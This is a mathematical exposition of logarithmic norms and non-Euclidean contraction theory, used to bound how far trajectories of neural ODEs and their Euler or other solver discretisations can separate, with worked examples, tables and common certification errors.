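# Logarithmic norms and non-Euclidean contraction for bounding neural network flows

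## Neural flows, trajectory separation and the logarithmic norm

A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE, or neural flow) is a machine-learning model that transforms its input by moving it along a vector field, with a neural network supplying the velocity at every point. The state x(t), a vector of n real numbers, starts at the input x(0) and follows

dx/dt = f(x)

until a final time T, when x(T) becomes the output. A small change in the input, in an external signal or in the network's weights puts the state on a different trajectory, so any guarantee about the model needs a bound on how far apart two trajectories can be at time T. The logarithmic norm of a matrix, which numerical analysts introduced in the 1950s to control errors in solving differential equations, gives such a bound as an exponential rate. Unlike the Lipschitz constant, the more familiar tool for the job, it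 can be negative, and a negative rate means that the trajectories approach each other.

### From residual networks to a differential equation

The neural ODE developed from the residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to the state instead of replacing it. In the notation of *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), layer k computes s_k = s_(k−1) + h_k(s_(k−1), w_k), where w_k are the layer's weights and h_k models the residual, the difference between two successive states. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, built on the observation that this update has the form of Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme for a differential equation, which follows the current velocity in a straight line for a short time and then recomputes it. In the limit of many layers and small steps, the updates become a differential equation.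 Chen and colleagues trained the network f in that equation directly and used a standard solver to compute x(T).

The correspondence is clearest in the single-layer case. Take a residual network with the update u_(k+1) = u_k + hσ(Au_k + b), where A is a weight matrix, b a bias vector, h a small step and σ an activation function, such as tanh or ReLU, applied to each coordinate separately. This is Euler's method for du/dt = σ(Au + b). In *Contractivity of neural ODEs*, Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues (2024) argue that for small h the stability of the network and that of the equation are closely related, at least when the equation is not stiff. An equation is stiff when some component decays so fast that Euler's method needs very small steps to follow it.

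On the MNIST handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues reached a test error of 0.42% with a neural ODE of 0.22 million parameters, compared with 0.41% for a residual network of 0.60 million. Their solver adjusted how often it evaluated f, and the number of evaluations rose during training. A neural ODE therefore has no fixed stack of layers whose bounds a verifier could multiply together, so it is more natural to bound the flow itself.

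### How far apart can two trajectories be?

Let x(t) and y(t) be two trajectories of the same neural ODE. The verifier wants a constant C, as small as possible, such that

‖x(T) − y(T)‖ ≤ C ‖x(0) − y(0)‖

for every pair of starting points, in some norm ‖·‖ that measures distance. Suppose an attacker can shift the input by at most ε. Then the output shifts by at most Cε, and if the classifier's decision cannot change within that radius, the attack fails whatever its method. A small C is also something a designer can aim for: Davydov and Bullo (2024), in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, cite several studies in which neural ODEs and related models became more robust to adversarial perturbations once training forced their trajectories together.

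The classical bound uses the Lipschitz constant L of f, the largest ratio of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ to ‖x − y‖. The distance between two trajectories grows at a rate no greater than the difference between their velocities, which is at most L times that distance. Over time T, the distance therefore grows by a factor of at most e^(LT).

That bound is correct but often too loose to be useful. For the one-dimensional equation dx/dt = −10x, the Lipschitz constant is 10, so over one unit of time the bound allows the distance between two solutions to grow by a factor of e^10, about 22,000. The distance is actually multiplied by e^(−10), about 0.000045, as is every solution. The bound is therefore too large by a factor of e^20, about 485 million.

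The functions f and −f have the same Lipschitz constant L. For example, dx/dt = +10x has the same constant as the equation above, and for it the factor e^10 is exact. Following −f is the same as running the flow of f backwards, so a bound that depends only on L has to cover both directions of time. This matters for neural flows because many of them add a leak term to the network's output, a linear decay −Cx, where C is now a diagonal matrix of nonnegative decay rates. A stronger leak pulls trajectories together faster but typically makes L larger.

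### Definition and formulas

One residual layer with a small step h maps x to x + hf(x). Write J for the Jacobian of f at x, the matrix of its partial derivatives. The layer multiplies a tiny difference between two states by I + hJ, where I is the identity matrix, and the largest factor by which it can stretch such a difference is the induced norm ‖I + hJ‖, the maximum of ‖(I + hJ)v‖ over vectors v of length 1. The triangle inequality bounds this by 1 + h‖J‖, and that is the step at which the sign disappears. Keeping I and hJ together inside the norm preserves it. The logarithmic norm, or matrix measure, of a square matrix A is

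μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h falls to 0.

A layer with step h then stretches differences by about 1 + hμ(J). If μ(J) stays below some number b, the T/h layers stretch them by at most about (1 + hb)^(T/h), which tends to e^(bT) as h shrinks. For the 1×1 matrix −10, the quotient is (|1 − 10h| − 1)/h, which equals −10 for every h up to 0.1. The bound is therefore e^(−10T), which is the exact factor by which the flow shrinks differences.

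The linear system dx/dt = Ax has the matrix exponential e^(At) as its solution operator. *What Is the Logarithmic Norm?* (2022) gives a short proof that ‖e^(At)‖ ≤ e^(μ(A)t) for all t ≥ 0, and that no smaller constant can replace μ(A). Despite its name, μ is not a norm, because it can be negative, as in μ(−I) = −1. Taking the limit in its definition as h approaches 0 from below gives −μ(−A), which is generally a different number and bounds the growth rate from below.

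Each choice of vector norm has its own logarithmic norm. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of the coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest absolute value. For a real matrix with entries a_ij, where i numbers the row and j the column, the formulas are:

- ℓ1: μ1(A) = the maximum over columns j of a_jj + Σ |a_ij|, summing over i ≠ j
- ℓ2: μ2(A) = the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part, (A + Aᵀ)/2
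- ℓ∞: μ∞(A) = the maximum over rows i of a_ii + Σ |a_ij|, summing over j ≠ i

The ℓ∞ formula follows from the matrix norm, which is the largest row sum of absolute values. Row i of I + hA has the sum |1 + ha_ii| + h Σ_{j≠i} |a_ij|, and for small h the first term is 1 + ha_ii because that quantity is positive. Taking the largest row sum, subtracting 1 and dividing by h gives μ∞(A) = max_i (a_ii + Σ_{j≠i} |a_ij|). Hence μ∞(A) is negative exactly when every diagonal entry is negative and its absolute value exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The ℓ1 formula is the ℓ∞ formula applied to the transpose. In the Euclidean case, the square of ‖I + hA‖ is the largest eigenvalue of I + h(A + Aᵀ) + h²AᵀA. Taking the square root to first order in h, subtracting 1 and dividing by h gives half the largest eigenvalue of A + Aᵀ.

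A small example shows how much it matters that logarithmic norms can be negative. Let J have the rows (−3, 1) and (0, −2). Its column sums are −3 and −1, so μ1(J) = −1, the larger of the two. Its row sums are both −2, so μ∞(J) = −2. Its symmetric part has the rows (−3, 0.5) and (0.5, −2), with eigenvalues −2.5 ± √0.5, so μ2(J) ≈ −1.793. The table lists these values and the ordinary norms, the bounds they give for dx/dt = Jx over one unit of time, and the true worst-case factor ‖e^J‖.

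| Norm | ‖J‖ | μ(J) | Bound e^‖J‖ | Bound e^μ(J) | True factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 3 | −1 | 20.1 | 0.368 | 0.221 |
| ℓ2 | 3.257 | −1.793 | 26.0 | 0.166 | 0.162 |
| ℓ∞ | 4 | −2 | 54.6 | 0.135 | 0.135 |

The bounds from ordinary norms all allow the distance to grow at least twentyfold, while those from logarithmic norms all prove that it shrinks. The ℓ∞ logarithmic norm gives the best possible decay rate here, because J has eigenvalues −3 and −2, and a difference along the eigenvector for −2 decays at rate 2 in any norm. The ranking of the three norms depends on the matrix. For a 6×6 tridiagonal test matrix in *What Is the Logarithmic Norm?*, μ1 is −4.5, μ2 is −4.24 and μ∞ is −3. Rescaling the coordinates can also change the ranking.

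### Rules of calculation

The logarithmic norm obeys a few rules that make it practical for networks. For square matrices A and B, a real number c and a weight θ between 0 and 1:

- μ(A + B) ≤ μ(A) + μ(B) (subadditivity)
- μ(θA + (1 − θ)B) ≤ θμ(A) + (1 − θ)μ(B) (convexity)
- μ(A + cI) = μ(A) + c (shift)
- α(A) ≤ μ(A) ≤ ‖A‖

Here α(A) is the spectral abscissa, the largest real part among the eigenvalues of A.

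Subadditivity lets a verifier bound the leak and the learned part of a vector field separately and add the results, though the combined bound is somewhat looser. When the leak has the same strength c in every coordinate, the separation adds no looseness, because the shift rule is an equality and the leak lowers the logarithmic norm by exactly c. Subtracting 5I from the matrix J above lowers μ∞ from −2 to −7 but raises the ordinary ℓ∞ norm from 4 to 9, so the Lipschitz bound gets worse even though the system becomes more stable.

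The Jacobian of a nonlinear network varies with the state. For a single layer, it depends on the state only through the derivatives of the activation functions. Each derivative ranges over an interval, so together they range over a box. The logarithmic norm is a convex function of these derivatives, so it reaches its maximum over the box at a corner. Bounding it over all states therefore requires checking only the corners, though their number doubles with each added neuron.

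A related inequality, |μ(A) − μ(B)| ≤ ‖A − B‖, bounds the effect of uncertainty about the weights. If a perturbation changes the Jacobian by at most δ in norm, the rate changes by at most δ.

By the last rule in the list, μ lies between two better-known quantities. Davydov and Bullo draw a parallel with discrete time, where the norm of a matrix is an upper bound on its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. In continuous time, the logarithmic norm μ(A) is likewise an upper bound on the spectral abscissa α(A). The inequality is therefore a convenient check on code, since a computed μ(A) below α(A) must be an error.

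### The one-sided Lipschitz constant

What the logarithmic norm does for a matrix, the one-sided Lipschitz constant does for a nonlinear vector field. In the Euclidean norm its meaning is geometric. Half the squared distance between two trajectories changes at the rate ⟨f(x) − f(y), x − y⟩, the inner product of the velocity difference with the displacement, so only the component of the velocity difference along the line joining the two states alters their distance. A number b is a one-sided Lipschitz constant of f if

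⟨f(x) − f(y), x − y⟩ ≤ b ‖x − y‖² for all x and y,

and the verifier wants the smallest such b. Guglielmi and colleagues use this condition to obtain the constant C = e^(bT). For a pure rotation in the plane, with velocity (−10x2, 10x1) at the point (x1, x2), the Lipschitz constant is 10 while the inner product always vanishes. The smallest b is 0 and C = 1, as it should be, since a rotation preserves Euclidean distances.

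The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms do not come from an inner product. Davydov, Jafarpour and Bullo (2021), in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory for Robust Nonlinear Stability*, put in its place a "weak pairing", a function of two vectors that keeps enough of the inner product's properties to do the same work for an arbitrary norm. They showed that for a continuously differentiable f on a convex set the smallest one-sided Lipschitz constant is

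osL(f) = the supremum of μ(Df(x)) over all states x in the set,

where Df(x) is the Jacobian at x. The ordinary Lipschitz constant is the supremum of ‖Df(x)‖, so the two definitions differ only in the function that they apply to the Jacobian, and osL(f) can never exceed L. A similar formula holds for ReLU networks, whose Jacobian does not exist at the kinks, if the supremum leaves those points out.

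The conditions can also be stated without derivatives. In the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two states x and y is the largest coordinate gap |x_i − y_i|, and (x_i − y_i)(f_i(x) − f_i(y)) must be at most b(x_i − y_i)² for every coordinate i that attains this gap. In the ℓ1 norm, the sum over all coordinates of the velocity differences f_i(x) − f_i(y), each multiplied by the sign of x_i − y_i, must be at most b‖x − y‖1.

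Davydov and colleagues also proved that, on a convex set that no trajectory leaves, μ(Df(x)) ≤ b at every state if and only if the distance between any two trajectories at every time t is at most e^(bt) times their initial distance. The smallest such b is therefore the best exponential rate that holds for all pairs of trajectories and all times in the chosen norm. A vector field is contracting if this b is negative. All its trajectories then approach one another exponentially, and if f does not depend on time, they converge to a single equilibrium.

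In one dimension, osL(f) is the largest slope of f, and L is the largest absolute slope. The scalar neural ODE dx/dt = −3x + tanh(x) has slopes between −3 and −2, because the derivative of tanh lies between 0 and 1. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore 3 and its one-sided constant is −2. After one unit of time, the Lipschitz constant guarantees only that the separation between two trajectories has grown by a factor of at most about 20, while the one-sided constant guarantees that it has shrunk to at most about 13.5% of its initial value.

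### Why negative eigenvalues are not enough

For a linear system with a constant matrix A, all solutions decay to zero if and only if α(A) < 0. For a neural ODE, checking that the Jacobian has eigenvalues with negative real parts at every state does not ensure that trajectories converge, and it gives no bound on their separation at time T. This test is easier to pass than the corresponding test on μ, because α is never larger than μ.

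Even in a linear system, the eigenvalues alone don't show how far trajectories can separate over a finite time. The spectral abscissa determines the long-run growth rate of ‖e^(At)‖, while μ(A) is its initial growth rate. Let A have rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1). Both eigenvalues are −1, which implies eventual decay, but μ∞(A) = 9, which implies that the ℓ∞ norm grows at first. Specifically, e^(At) is e^(−t) times the matrix with rows (1, 10t) and (0, 1), so its ℓ∞ norm is e^(−t)(1 + 10t). At t = 1, when a neural ODE with T = 1 produces its output, this norm is 11/e, so the separation between two trajectories can be about four times its initial size.

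The other reason is that the Jacobian changes along a trajectory. A small difference v between two neighbouring trajectories follows dv/dt = J(t)v, where J(t) is the Jacobian at the state reached at time t, and Guglielmi and colleagues stress that for such time-varying systems negative real parts at every instant do not guarantee stability. A network with two ReLU units is enough to show it. Let

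dx/dt = −x + ReLU(Wx + b(t)),

where W has the rows (0, 10) and (−10, 0) and b(t) is an external input. If the two units currently have slopes d1 and d2, each 0 or 1, the Jacobian has the rows (−1, 10d1) and (−10d2, −1). Its eigenvalues are −1 ± 10i√(d1d2), so their real part is −1 in every state and for every input.

Now let the input hold unit 1 on and unit 2 off for one unit of time, then unit 1 off and unit 2 on for another. During the first phase, the difference between two trajectories is multiplied by e^(−1) times the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1). During the second, it is multiplied by e^(−1) times the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (−10, 1). Over both phases, the difference is multiplied by e^(−2) times the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (−10, −99), whose largest eigenvalue in absolute value is about −98. A difference along the corresponding eigenvector therefore grows by a factor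 of roughly 13 every two time units, as long as the input keeps both trajectories in this pattern.

Eigenvalues are not enough here because two matrices can each shrink every vector in the long run and still have a product that expands some vectors. Norms satisfy ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖‖B‖, so a bound on the logarithmic norm that holds at every instant in one fixed norm limits growth under any sequence of Jacobians. In the example, μ2 reaches 4 and μ∞ reaches 9, so neither certifies contraction. However, μ can also be positive for a stable system.

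### History

Germund Dahlquist and Sergei Lozinskii both introduced the logarithmic norm in 1958. Söderlind's survey *The logarithmic norm. History and modern theory* (2006) traces Dahlquist's version to his thesis, where he wanted error bounds for initial value problems that distinguish forward from reverse time, and describes the later extension to nonlinear maps and unbounded operators. Charles Desoer and Mathukumalli Vidyasagar brought the logarithmic norm into control theory, and Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine later coined the term "contraction analysis" for the study of systems whose trajectories converge towards each other. Fang and Kincaid (1996) appear to have been the first to apply the logarithmic norm to neural networks. Their *Stability analysis of dynamical neural networks* derived testable conditions for exponential stability in models including the Hopfield network,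 a recurrent model in which each unit's state decays while a weighted sum of the units' activations drives it. *Nonlinear measures* extended the idea from matrices to nonlinear maps, in a form close to the ℓ1 one-sided Lipschitz constant. Euclidean norms still dominated contraction theory until the 2020s, when weak pairings put ℓ1 and ℓ∞ on an equal footing and Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo (2021), in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks*, developed the non-Euclidean analysis for Hopfield, firing-rate and other network models. Davydov and Bullo list eight identical or nearly identical versions of the one-sided Lipschitz condition from separate literatures, including "QUAD", "dissipative Lipschitz" and "uniformly decreasing" maps, so a search under one name will miss results published under the others.

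## From a logarithmic-norm bound to a bound on separation

The bound on separation from the previous section also holds locally. If μ(Df(x)) ≤ b at every state x in a convex region, then as long as two trajectories both stay in that region,

‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ e^(bt) ‖x(0) − y(0)‖.

The proof is short, and a certificate can fail if any of the proof's hypotheses does not hold. The version below follows Davydov and colleagues and assumes for now that f is continuously differentiable.

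### The separation theorem

Write v(t) = x(t) − y(t) for the difference between the trajectories. Its velocity is f(x) − f(y), and the proof begins by expressing this as a matrix times v. Because the region is convex, it contains the straight segment from y to x. Integrating the Jacobian along the segment gives

f(x) − f(y) = Mv, where M = ∫ Df(y + sv) ds for s from 0 to 1.

M is an average of Jacobians, and the logarithmic norm is convex, so μ(M) is at most the average of μ(Df) along the segment. Hence μ(M) ≤ b.

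The next step bounds the growth of ‖v‖. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms have kinks, so ‖v(t)‖ may lack an ordinary derivative at some times. The upper right derivative D⁺‖v(t)‖, which is the limit superior of (‖v(t + h)‖ − ‖v(t)‖)/h as h falls to 0, takes its place. Over a short time h, v(t + h) equals (I + hM)v(t) up to an error that vanishes faster than h, so ‖v(t + h)‖ is at most ‖I + hM‖ ‖v(t)‖ plus that error. Subtracting ‖v(t)‖, dividing by h and letting h fall to 0 turns the matrix norm into the logarithmic norm:

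D⁺‖v(t)‖ ≤ μ(M) ‖v(t)‖ ≤ b ‖v(t)‖.

The left-hand inequality is Coppel's inequality.

The last inequality implies that the function e^(−bt)‖v(t)‖ has an upper right derivative of at most 0 at every time. A continuous function with this property never increases, so e^(−bt)‖v(t)‖ ≤ ‖v(0)‖, as claimed.

The theorem's convexity assumption matters. Take the scalar equation dx/dt = −x + tanh(20x), whose slope is 19 at the origin but below −0.97 wherever |x| ≥ 0.2. A trajectory from 0.3 converges to an equilibrium near 1, and one from −0.3 converges to an equilibrium near −1. The logarithmic norm is negative at every state they visit, yet the distance between them grows from 0.6 to about 2. The theorem does not apply because the segment between the two states crosses the origin, where the slope is positive.

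The rate need not be constant. If b(t) bounds the logarithmic norm at time t, the same argument gives the version in Neumaier (1993), *Global, rigorous and realistic bounds for the solution of dissipative differential equations*:

‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ exp(∫ b(s) ds) ‖x(0) − y(0)‖, integrating s from 0 to t.

This version suits neural ODEs whose weights change with time, and cases where the approximate location of the trajectories is known at each moment. The bound b(t) only has to hold on the segment between the two states at time t. Suppose b is 3 for the first 0.2 time units and −1 for the remaining 0.8. The integral of b is −0.2, so the final separation is at most 82% of its initial value. Using the worst rate, 3, throughout would allow the separation to grow about twentyfold.

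The theorem also gives a designer a quantity to control, the logarithmic norm. De Marinis and Guglielmi (2025), in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, look for the smallest change to the weight matrices that lowers this norm to a chosen bound, measuring the change in the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). They do this during training, and the resulting image classifiers were less vulnerable to adversarial attacks than the same classifiers with ordinary training.

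### Adding a disturbance

Often the two trajectories do not follow quite the same equation. Let x follow dx/dt = f(x), and let y follow dy/dt = f(y) + d(t), where the disturbance d(t) has norm at most ε. The triangle inequality adds ε to the earlier estimate:

D⁺‖v(t)‖ ≤ b ‖v(t)‖ + ε.

So ‖v(t)‖ can never exceed the solution of the scalar equation dz/dt = bz + ε that starts from z(0) = ‖v(0)‖. Solving that equation gives

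‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ e^(bt) ‖x(0) − y(0)‖ + ε(e^(bt) − 1)/b,

with εt as the last term when b = 0. Knowing only b and ε, nobody can improve on this, because a scalar linear equation with a constant disturbance attains it. Higueras and Söderlind (2002), in *Logarithmic norms and nonlinear DAE stability*, obtained perturbation bounds from differential inequalities of this kind in any norm, and extended them to equations with algebraic constraints.

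If b is negative, the disturbance contributes at most ε/|b|, however long the model runs. Banasiak considers this a main advantage over the classical Grönwall estimate, whose constants grow exponentially with time. If b and ε both vary with time, a disturbance at time s is multiplied by the exponential of the integral of b from s to t by the time it reaches t. An early error therefore fades in a contracting model but can outweigh later errors of the same size in an expanding one.

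To see what ε stands for in practice, consider the model

dx/dt = −Cx + σ(Wx + Bu),

with leak C, weights W, an external input u and an activation function whose slope lies between 0 and 1. All norms are ℓ∞.

- Input perturbations: if u changes by at most δ, the velocity changes by at most ‖B‖δ.
- Weight errors: replacing W by W + ΔW changes the velocity at y by at most ‖ΔW‖ ‖y‖, so the verifier also needs a bound on the size of the state. An error in a bias vector adds its own norm.
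- Model error: if the network stands in for a physical system with vector field g, the contribution to ε is the largest value of ‖f − g‖ over the states that the system visits.

Davydov and colleagues state the input case for any vector field with Lipschitz constant ℓ in u, which gives ε = ℓδ. The norm for u may differ from the norm for x, provided ℓ is defined with those same two norms. In the other two cases, if b comes from the nominal model, the verifier must bound the difference between the vector fields along the perturbed trajectory. If b comes from the perturbed model, the bound must hold along the nominal trajectory, which is often easier to compute.

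Suppose the initial states differ by 0.1 and every coordinate of every state stays between −5 and 5. With ‖B‖ = 1.5, an input change of 0.02 contributes 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.03 to ε. A weight error with ‖ΔW‖ = 0.004 contributes 0.004 × 5 = 0.02, and a model error adds 0.01, so ε = 0.06. The bound on the final separation then depends on b as follows.

| b | Bound at T = 1 | Bound at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
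| −2 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 2,863 |

For b = −2, the initial difference contributes almost nothing to the bound by T = 5, and the bound has settled at ε/|b| = 0.03. For b = 2, the bound at T = 1 is nine times the initial difference and may still be useful if the classifier has a wide margin. At T = 5 the bound exceeds 10, which gives no information because two states within 5 of the origin are at most 10 apart.

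A contracting model also keeps an equilibrium near the original one under small changes. Davydov and colleagues show that if f has one-sided Lipschitz constant −c, with c > 0, and an added vector field g has one-sided constant d < c, then f + g is contracting at rate c − d, and its equilibrium lies within ‖g(x*)‖/(c − d) of x*, the equilibrium of f. If the input keeps changing, the equilibrium moves with it. Davydov and Bullo bound the eventual distance between the state and the moving equilibrium by ℓ/c² times the fastest rate at which the input changes. Doubling the contraction rate cuts this tracking bound to a quarter, but only halves the bound for a fixed disturbance.

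### ReLU and the essential supremum

The proof of the separation theorem integrates the Jacobian along the segment between two states. For a ReLU network, the Jacobian does not exist where some unit's input is zero. If the same unit's input is zero at both states, the Jacobian may fail to exist at every point of the segment. The proof therefore needs more than the fact that the states without a Jacobian form a set of measure zero.

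In their work on continuous-time neural networks, Davydov and colleagues closed this gap. Let f be locally Lipschitz on an open convex set, which means that near every point some finite Lipschitz constant holds. Their theorem states that, for any number c,

osL(f) ≤ c if and only if μ(Df(x)) ≤ c for almost every x in the set.

The one-sided Lipschitz constant osL(f) is the essential supremum of μ(Df(x)), the smallest number that μ(Df(x)) exceeds only on a set of measure zero. This is well defined because, by Rademacher's theorem, the Jacobian of a locally Lipschitz function exists almost everywhere.

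The proof uses Clarke's generalised Jacobian. At a kink, this consists of the limits of the ordinary Jacobians at nearby points and all weighted averages of these limits. For f(x) = −x + 3ReLU(x), it is −1 to the left of the origin, 2 to the right, and the interval from −1 to 2 at the origin. By Clarke's version of the mean-value theorem, f(x) − f(y) = A(x − y) for some matrix A that is an average of generalised Jacobians along the segment between x and y. If μ(Df) ≤ c almost everywhere, the limits also satisfy the bound because μ is continuous, and their averages do because μ is convex. So μ(A) ≤ c, and the rest of the separation proof works with A in place of M. For the converse, if μ(Df) exceeds c at a point where f is differentiable, that point and some nearby point violate the one-sided Lipschitz condition.

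For a ReLU network, the Jacobian is constant on each piece where the set of active units does not change. The essential supremum is therefore a maximum over the pieces that have an interior. The verifier can ignore the boundaries, and it is best to do so because software can return a wrong derivative there. For example, software that sets the slope of ReLU to 0 at the origin returns the derivative 0 for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at x = 0, although this function equals x and has slope 1 everywhere.

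The local Lipschitz condition cannot be dropped. If a step function replaces ReLU, as in dx/dt = −x + sign(x), the derivative of the right-hand side is −1 everywhere except at the origin, which would suggest contraction. But trajectories that start just to the left and right of the origin converge to −1 and 1, so a network with binary activations needs a different argument.

### From the flow to Euler steps

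Everything so far concerns the exact solution x(T), but a deployed model returns the output of a numerical solver. The simplest solver is Euler's method with a fixed step h, which is also a residual network with shared weights:

x_(k+1) = x_k + hf(x_k).

Davydov and Bullo report that, in any norm, a Lipschitz vector field is contracting if and only if some step size h > 0 makes this update a contraction. A certificate must establish whether the h in use is small enough and what contraction factor it gives.

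One step multiplies the difference between two states by I + hM, where M is again an average of Jacobians. The derivation of the ℓ∞ formula needed a small h only to keep 1 + hM_ii from being negative. Whenever that holds in every row, the norm of I + hM is exactly 1 + hμ∞(M), and the same is true of ℓ1. So in both norms

‖I + hJ‖ = 1 + hμ(J) whenever h|J_ii| ≤ 1 for every negative diagonal entry J_ii.

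The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a row that violates it does not affect the bound as long as another row has a larger sum. If the condition holds at every state, it also holds for the averages M, and N = T/h steps multiply the distance by at most (1 + hb)^N. Because 1 + hb ≤ e^(hb), this factor is at most e^(bT). The certificate for the flow then applies to the Euler network without correction, provided that the Euler states of both runs stay in the region where b holds.

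Euler steps larger than the limit can increase distances even when the flow is contracting. For dx/dt = −10x, each Euler step of size 0.25 multiplies differences by −1.5, so the distance grows about fivefold over the four steps in one time unit. In a standard residual network h is 1, so the condition requires every diagonal entry of the residual branch's Jacobian to be at least −1.

*Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* (Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues, 2021) proves the corresponding result for implicit networks, whose output is a solution of x = F(x). Moving a fraction α of the way from x to F(x) is an Euler step of size α for dx/dt = F(x) − x. If osL(F) < 1, the update contracts in a weighted ℓ∞ norm by the factor 1 − α(1 − osL(F)), for every α up to 1/(1 − m), where m is a lower bound on the diagonal entries of the Jacobian of F. The paper's theorem for arbitrary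 norms guarantees contraction only for much smaller steps. With a condition number of 10 in both theorems, the best guaranteed factor is 0.9 per step in ℓ∞ and about 0.9976 in a general norm. At these rates, reducing an error a thousandfold would take 66 steps in ℓ∞ and about 2,900 in a general norm.

In the Euclidean norm, a second-order term remains. Expanding the square gives

‖v + h(f(x) − f(y))‖² ≤ (1 + 2hb + h²L²) ‖v‖²,

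where L is the ordinary Lipschitz constant. For b = 0, this is the factor √(1 + h²L²) that *Differentiating Nonsmooth Solutions to Parametric Monotone Inclusion Problems* (2022) derives for monotone operators, which are the negatives of vector fields with b ≤ 0. The extra term is not slack in the proof. For the rotation in the previous section, which has b = 0 and L = 10, an Euler step of size 0.1 multiplies distances by √2, and ten such steps multiply them by 32. With a hundred steps of size 0.01, the factor is still 1.64. A safe rule is to replace b by b + hL²/2 in the certificate, and a negative b then proves that the Euler network contracts only if h < 2|b|/L².

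Writing I + hM as e^(hM) minus the higher terms of the exponential series gives a bound that holds in every norm. The resulting factor, e^(hb) + e^(hL) − 1 − hL, appears in *Non-Euclidean Monotone Operator Theory and Applications* (2023) for negative b. *Non-Euclidean Enriched Contraction Theory for Monotone Operators and Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2025) presents simulations in which its own condition permits larger steps than the 2023 theorem does.

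### Other solvers

Other solvers have different factors. Heun's method, a common second-order scheme, returns the average of the current state and the state after two Euler steps. Its factor in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ is therefore at most (1 + (1 + hb)²)/2, under the same condition on h as for Euler's method. Implicit Euler evaluates the velocity at the end of the step, so it multiplies differences by the inverse of I − hM. An inequality in Neumaier bounds the norm of this inverse by 1/(1 − hb), in any norm, as long as hb < 1, which is true for every step size if b is negative.

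The table compares the guaranteed factors over one time unit for b = −2, L = 5 and ten steps of size 0.1.

| Method | Norm | Factor per step | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact flow | any | e^(hb) | 0.135 |
| Euler | ℓ1, ℓ∞ | 1 + hb | 0.107 |
| Heun | ℓ1, ℓ∞ | 1 + hb + h²b²/2 | 0.137 |
| Implicit Euler | any | 1/(1 − hb) | 0.162 |
| Euler | ℓ2 | √(1 + 2hb + h²L²) | 0.444 |
| Euler | any | e^(hb) + e^(hL) − 1 − hL | 0.718 |

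The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are not always better than the Euclidean norm. For a linear system with matrix J, each step of the trapezoidal rule multiplies the difference between two solutions by (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), where A = hJ/2 and h is the step size. If μ2(A) ≤ 0, this never increases Euclidean distances, however large the step. Neumaier shows that the same is not true in the ℓ∞ norm. If A has rows (−2, 2) and (0, 0), then μ∞(A) = 0, but (I − A)⁻¹(I + A) has ℓ∞ norm 5/3.

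Adaptive solvers choose each step size from an estimate of the local error, so two nearby inputs can produce different sequences of steps. We then can't compare the two computed solutions by applying the same step to both states. One alternative is to bound the solver's error separately. If the computed output is always within E of the exact x(T), the computed outputs for two inputs are at most 2E further apart than the exact ones.

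The one-sided Lipschitz constant also helps bound a numerical solver's total error. Suppose each step introduces an error of at most r, including rounding, and the integral of b over each step is at most some κ < 0. Neumaier proves that if the solver starts from the exact initial state, its total error never exceeds r/(1 − e^κ). For b = −2 and steps of 0.1, this bound is about 5.5r at any time. For b = 2, the same recursion gives about 29r after one time unit. The solver's tolerance setting cannot replace r, which must be a proven bound, because Neumaier warns that the local error control in ordinary solvers can be unreliable when the user needs a given global accuracy. For Euler's method, *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (2026) derives such an error bound between a neural ODE and the corresponding residual network, which agree in the limit of small steps.

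Alternatively, the verifier can analyse the solver itself, as *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023) does with a framework called GAINS. For a set of inputs, GAINS computes interval bounds on the solver's local error estimate, determines whether the solver could increase, keep or decrease its step, and tracks every possibility in a graph. The resulting bounds apply to the program's output. The choice of solver can matter in practice. When *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (2025) tested less accurate solvers on CIFAR-10 images, both clean accuracy and robustness fell steadily. A certificate should therefore name the solver and its step rule, and anyone who changes either has to check it again.

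### Common errors

It is a mistake to use the maximum of μ(Df) over many sampled states as b, because that maximum is only a lower bound on the supremum and a certificate needs an upper bound. In the earlier example, dx/dt = −x + tanh(20x), test points at ±0.2, ±0.6 and ±1 all give slopes below −0.97, which suggests strong contraction. But the supremum is 19, and trajectories from −0.01 and 0.01 end up about 2 apart. A sample where μ(Df) exceeds a claimed b refutes the claim, but proving the claim requires an upper bound derived from the weights, by the methods for one tanh or ReLU layer or their extensions to deeper vector fields.

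Another mistake is to keep using a local b after a trajectory has left the region where it holds. For example, with a constant input of −1.5 added to the same equation, two nearby trajectories that start at about 0.9 both move left. By the time they reach 0.2, their separation has halved, which matches the local rate of about −1. They then cross the steep part near the origin, and at −0.2 their separation is 1.6 times its initial value, although the local rate still implies a decrease. As a remedy, Davydov and Bullo describe finding a convex set that lies inside the region where the bound holds and that no trajectory leaves. If the certificate allows for a disturbance, that set must also contain the disturbed trajectories.

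The remaining error is mixing norms. The initial distance, b, ε and the final distance must all refer to the same norm, or the certificate must include conversion factors. For a state with 784 coordinates, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size δ can have a Euclidean length of 28δ. Using a weighted norm, such as the largest |x_i|/η_i, and then converting back to the plain ℓ∞ norm multiplies the bound by at most η_max/η_min. This factor appears only once, so the decay from a negative b eventually outweighs it.

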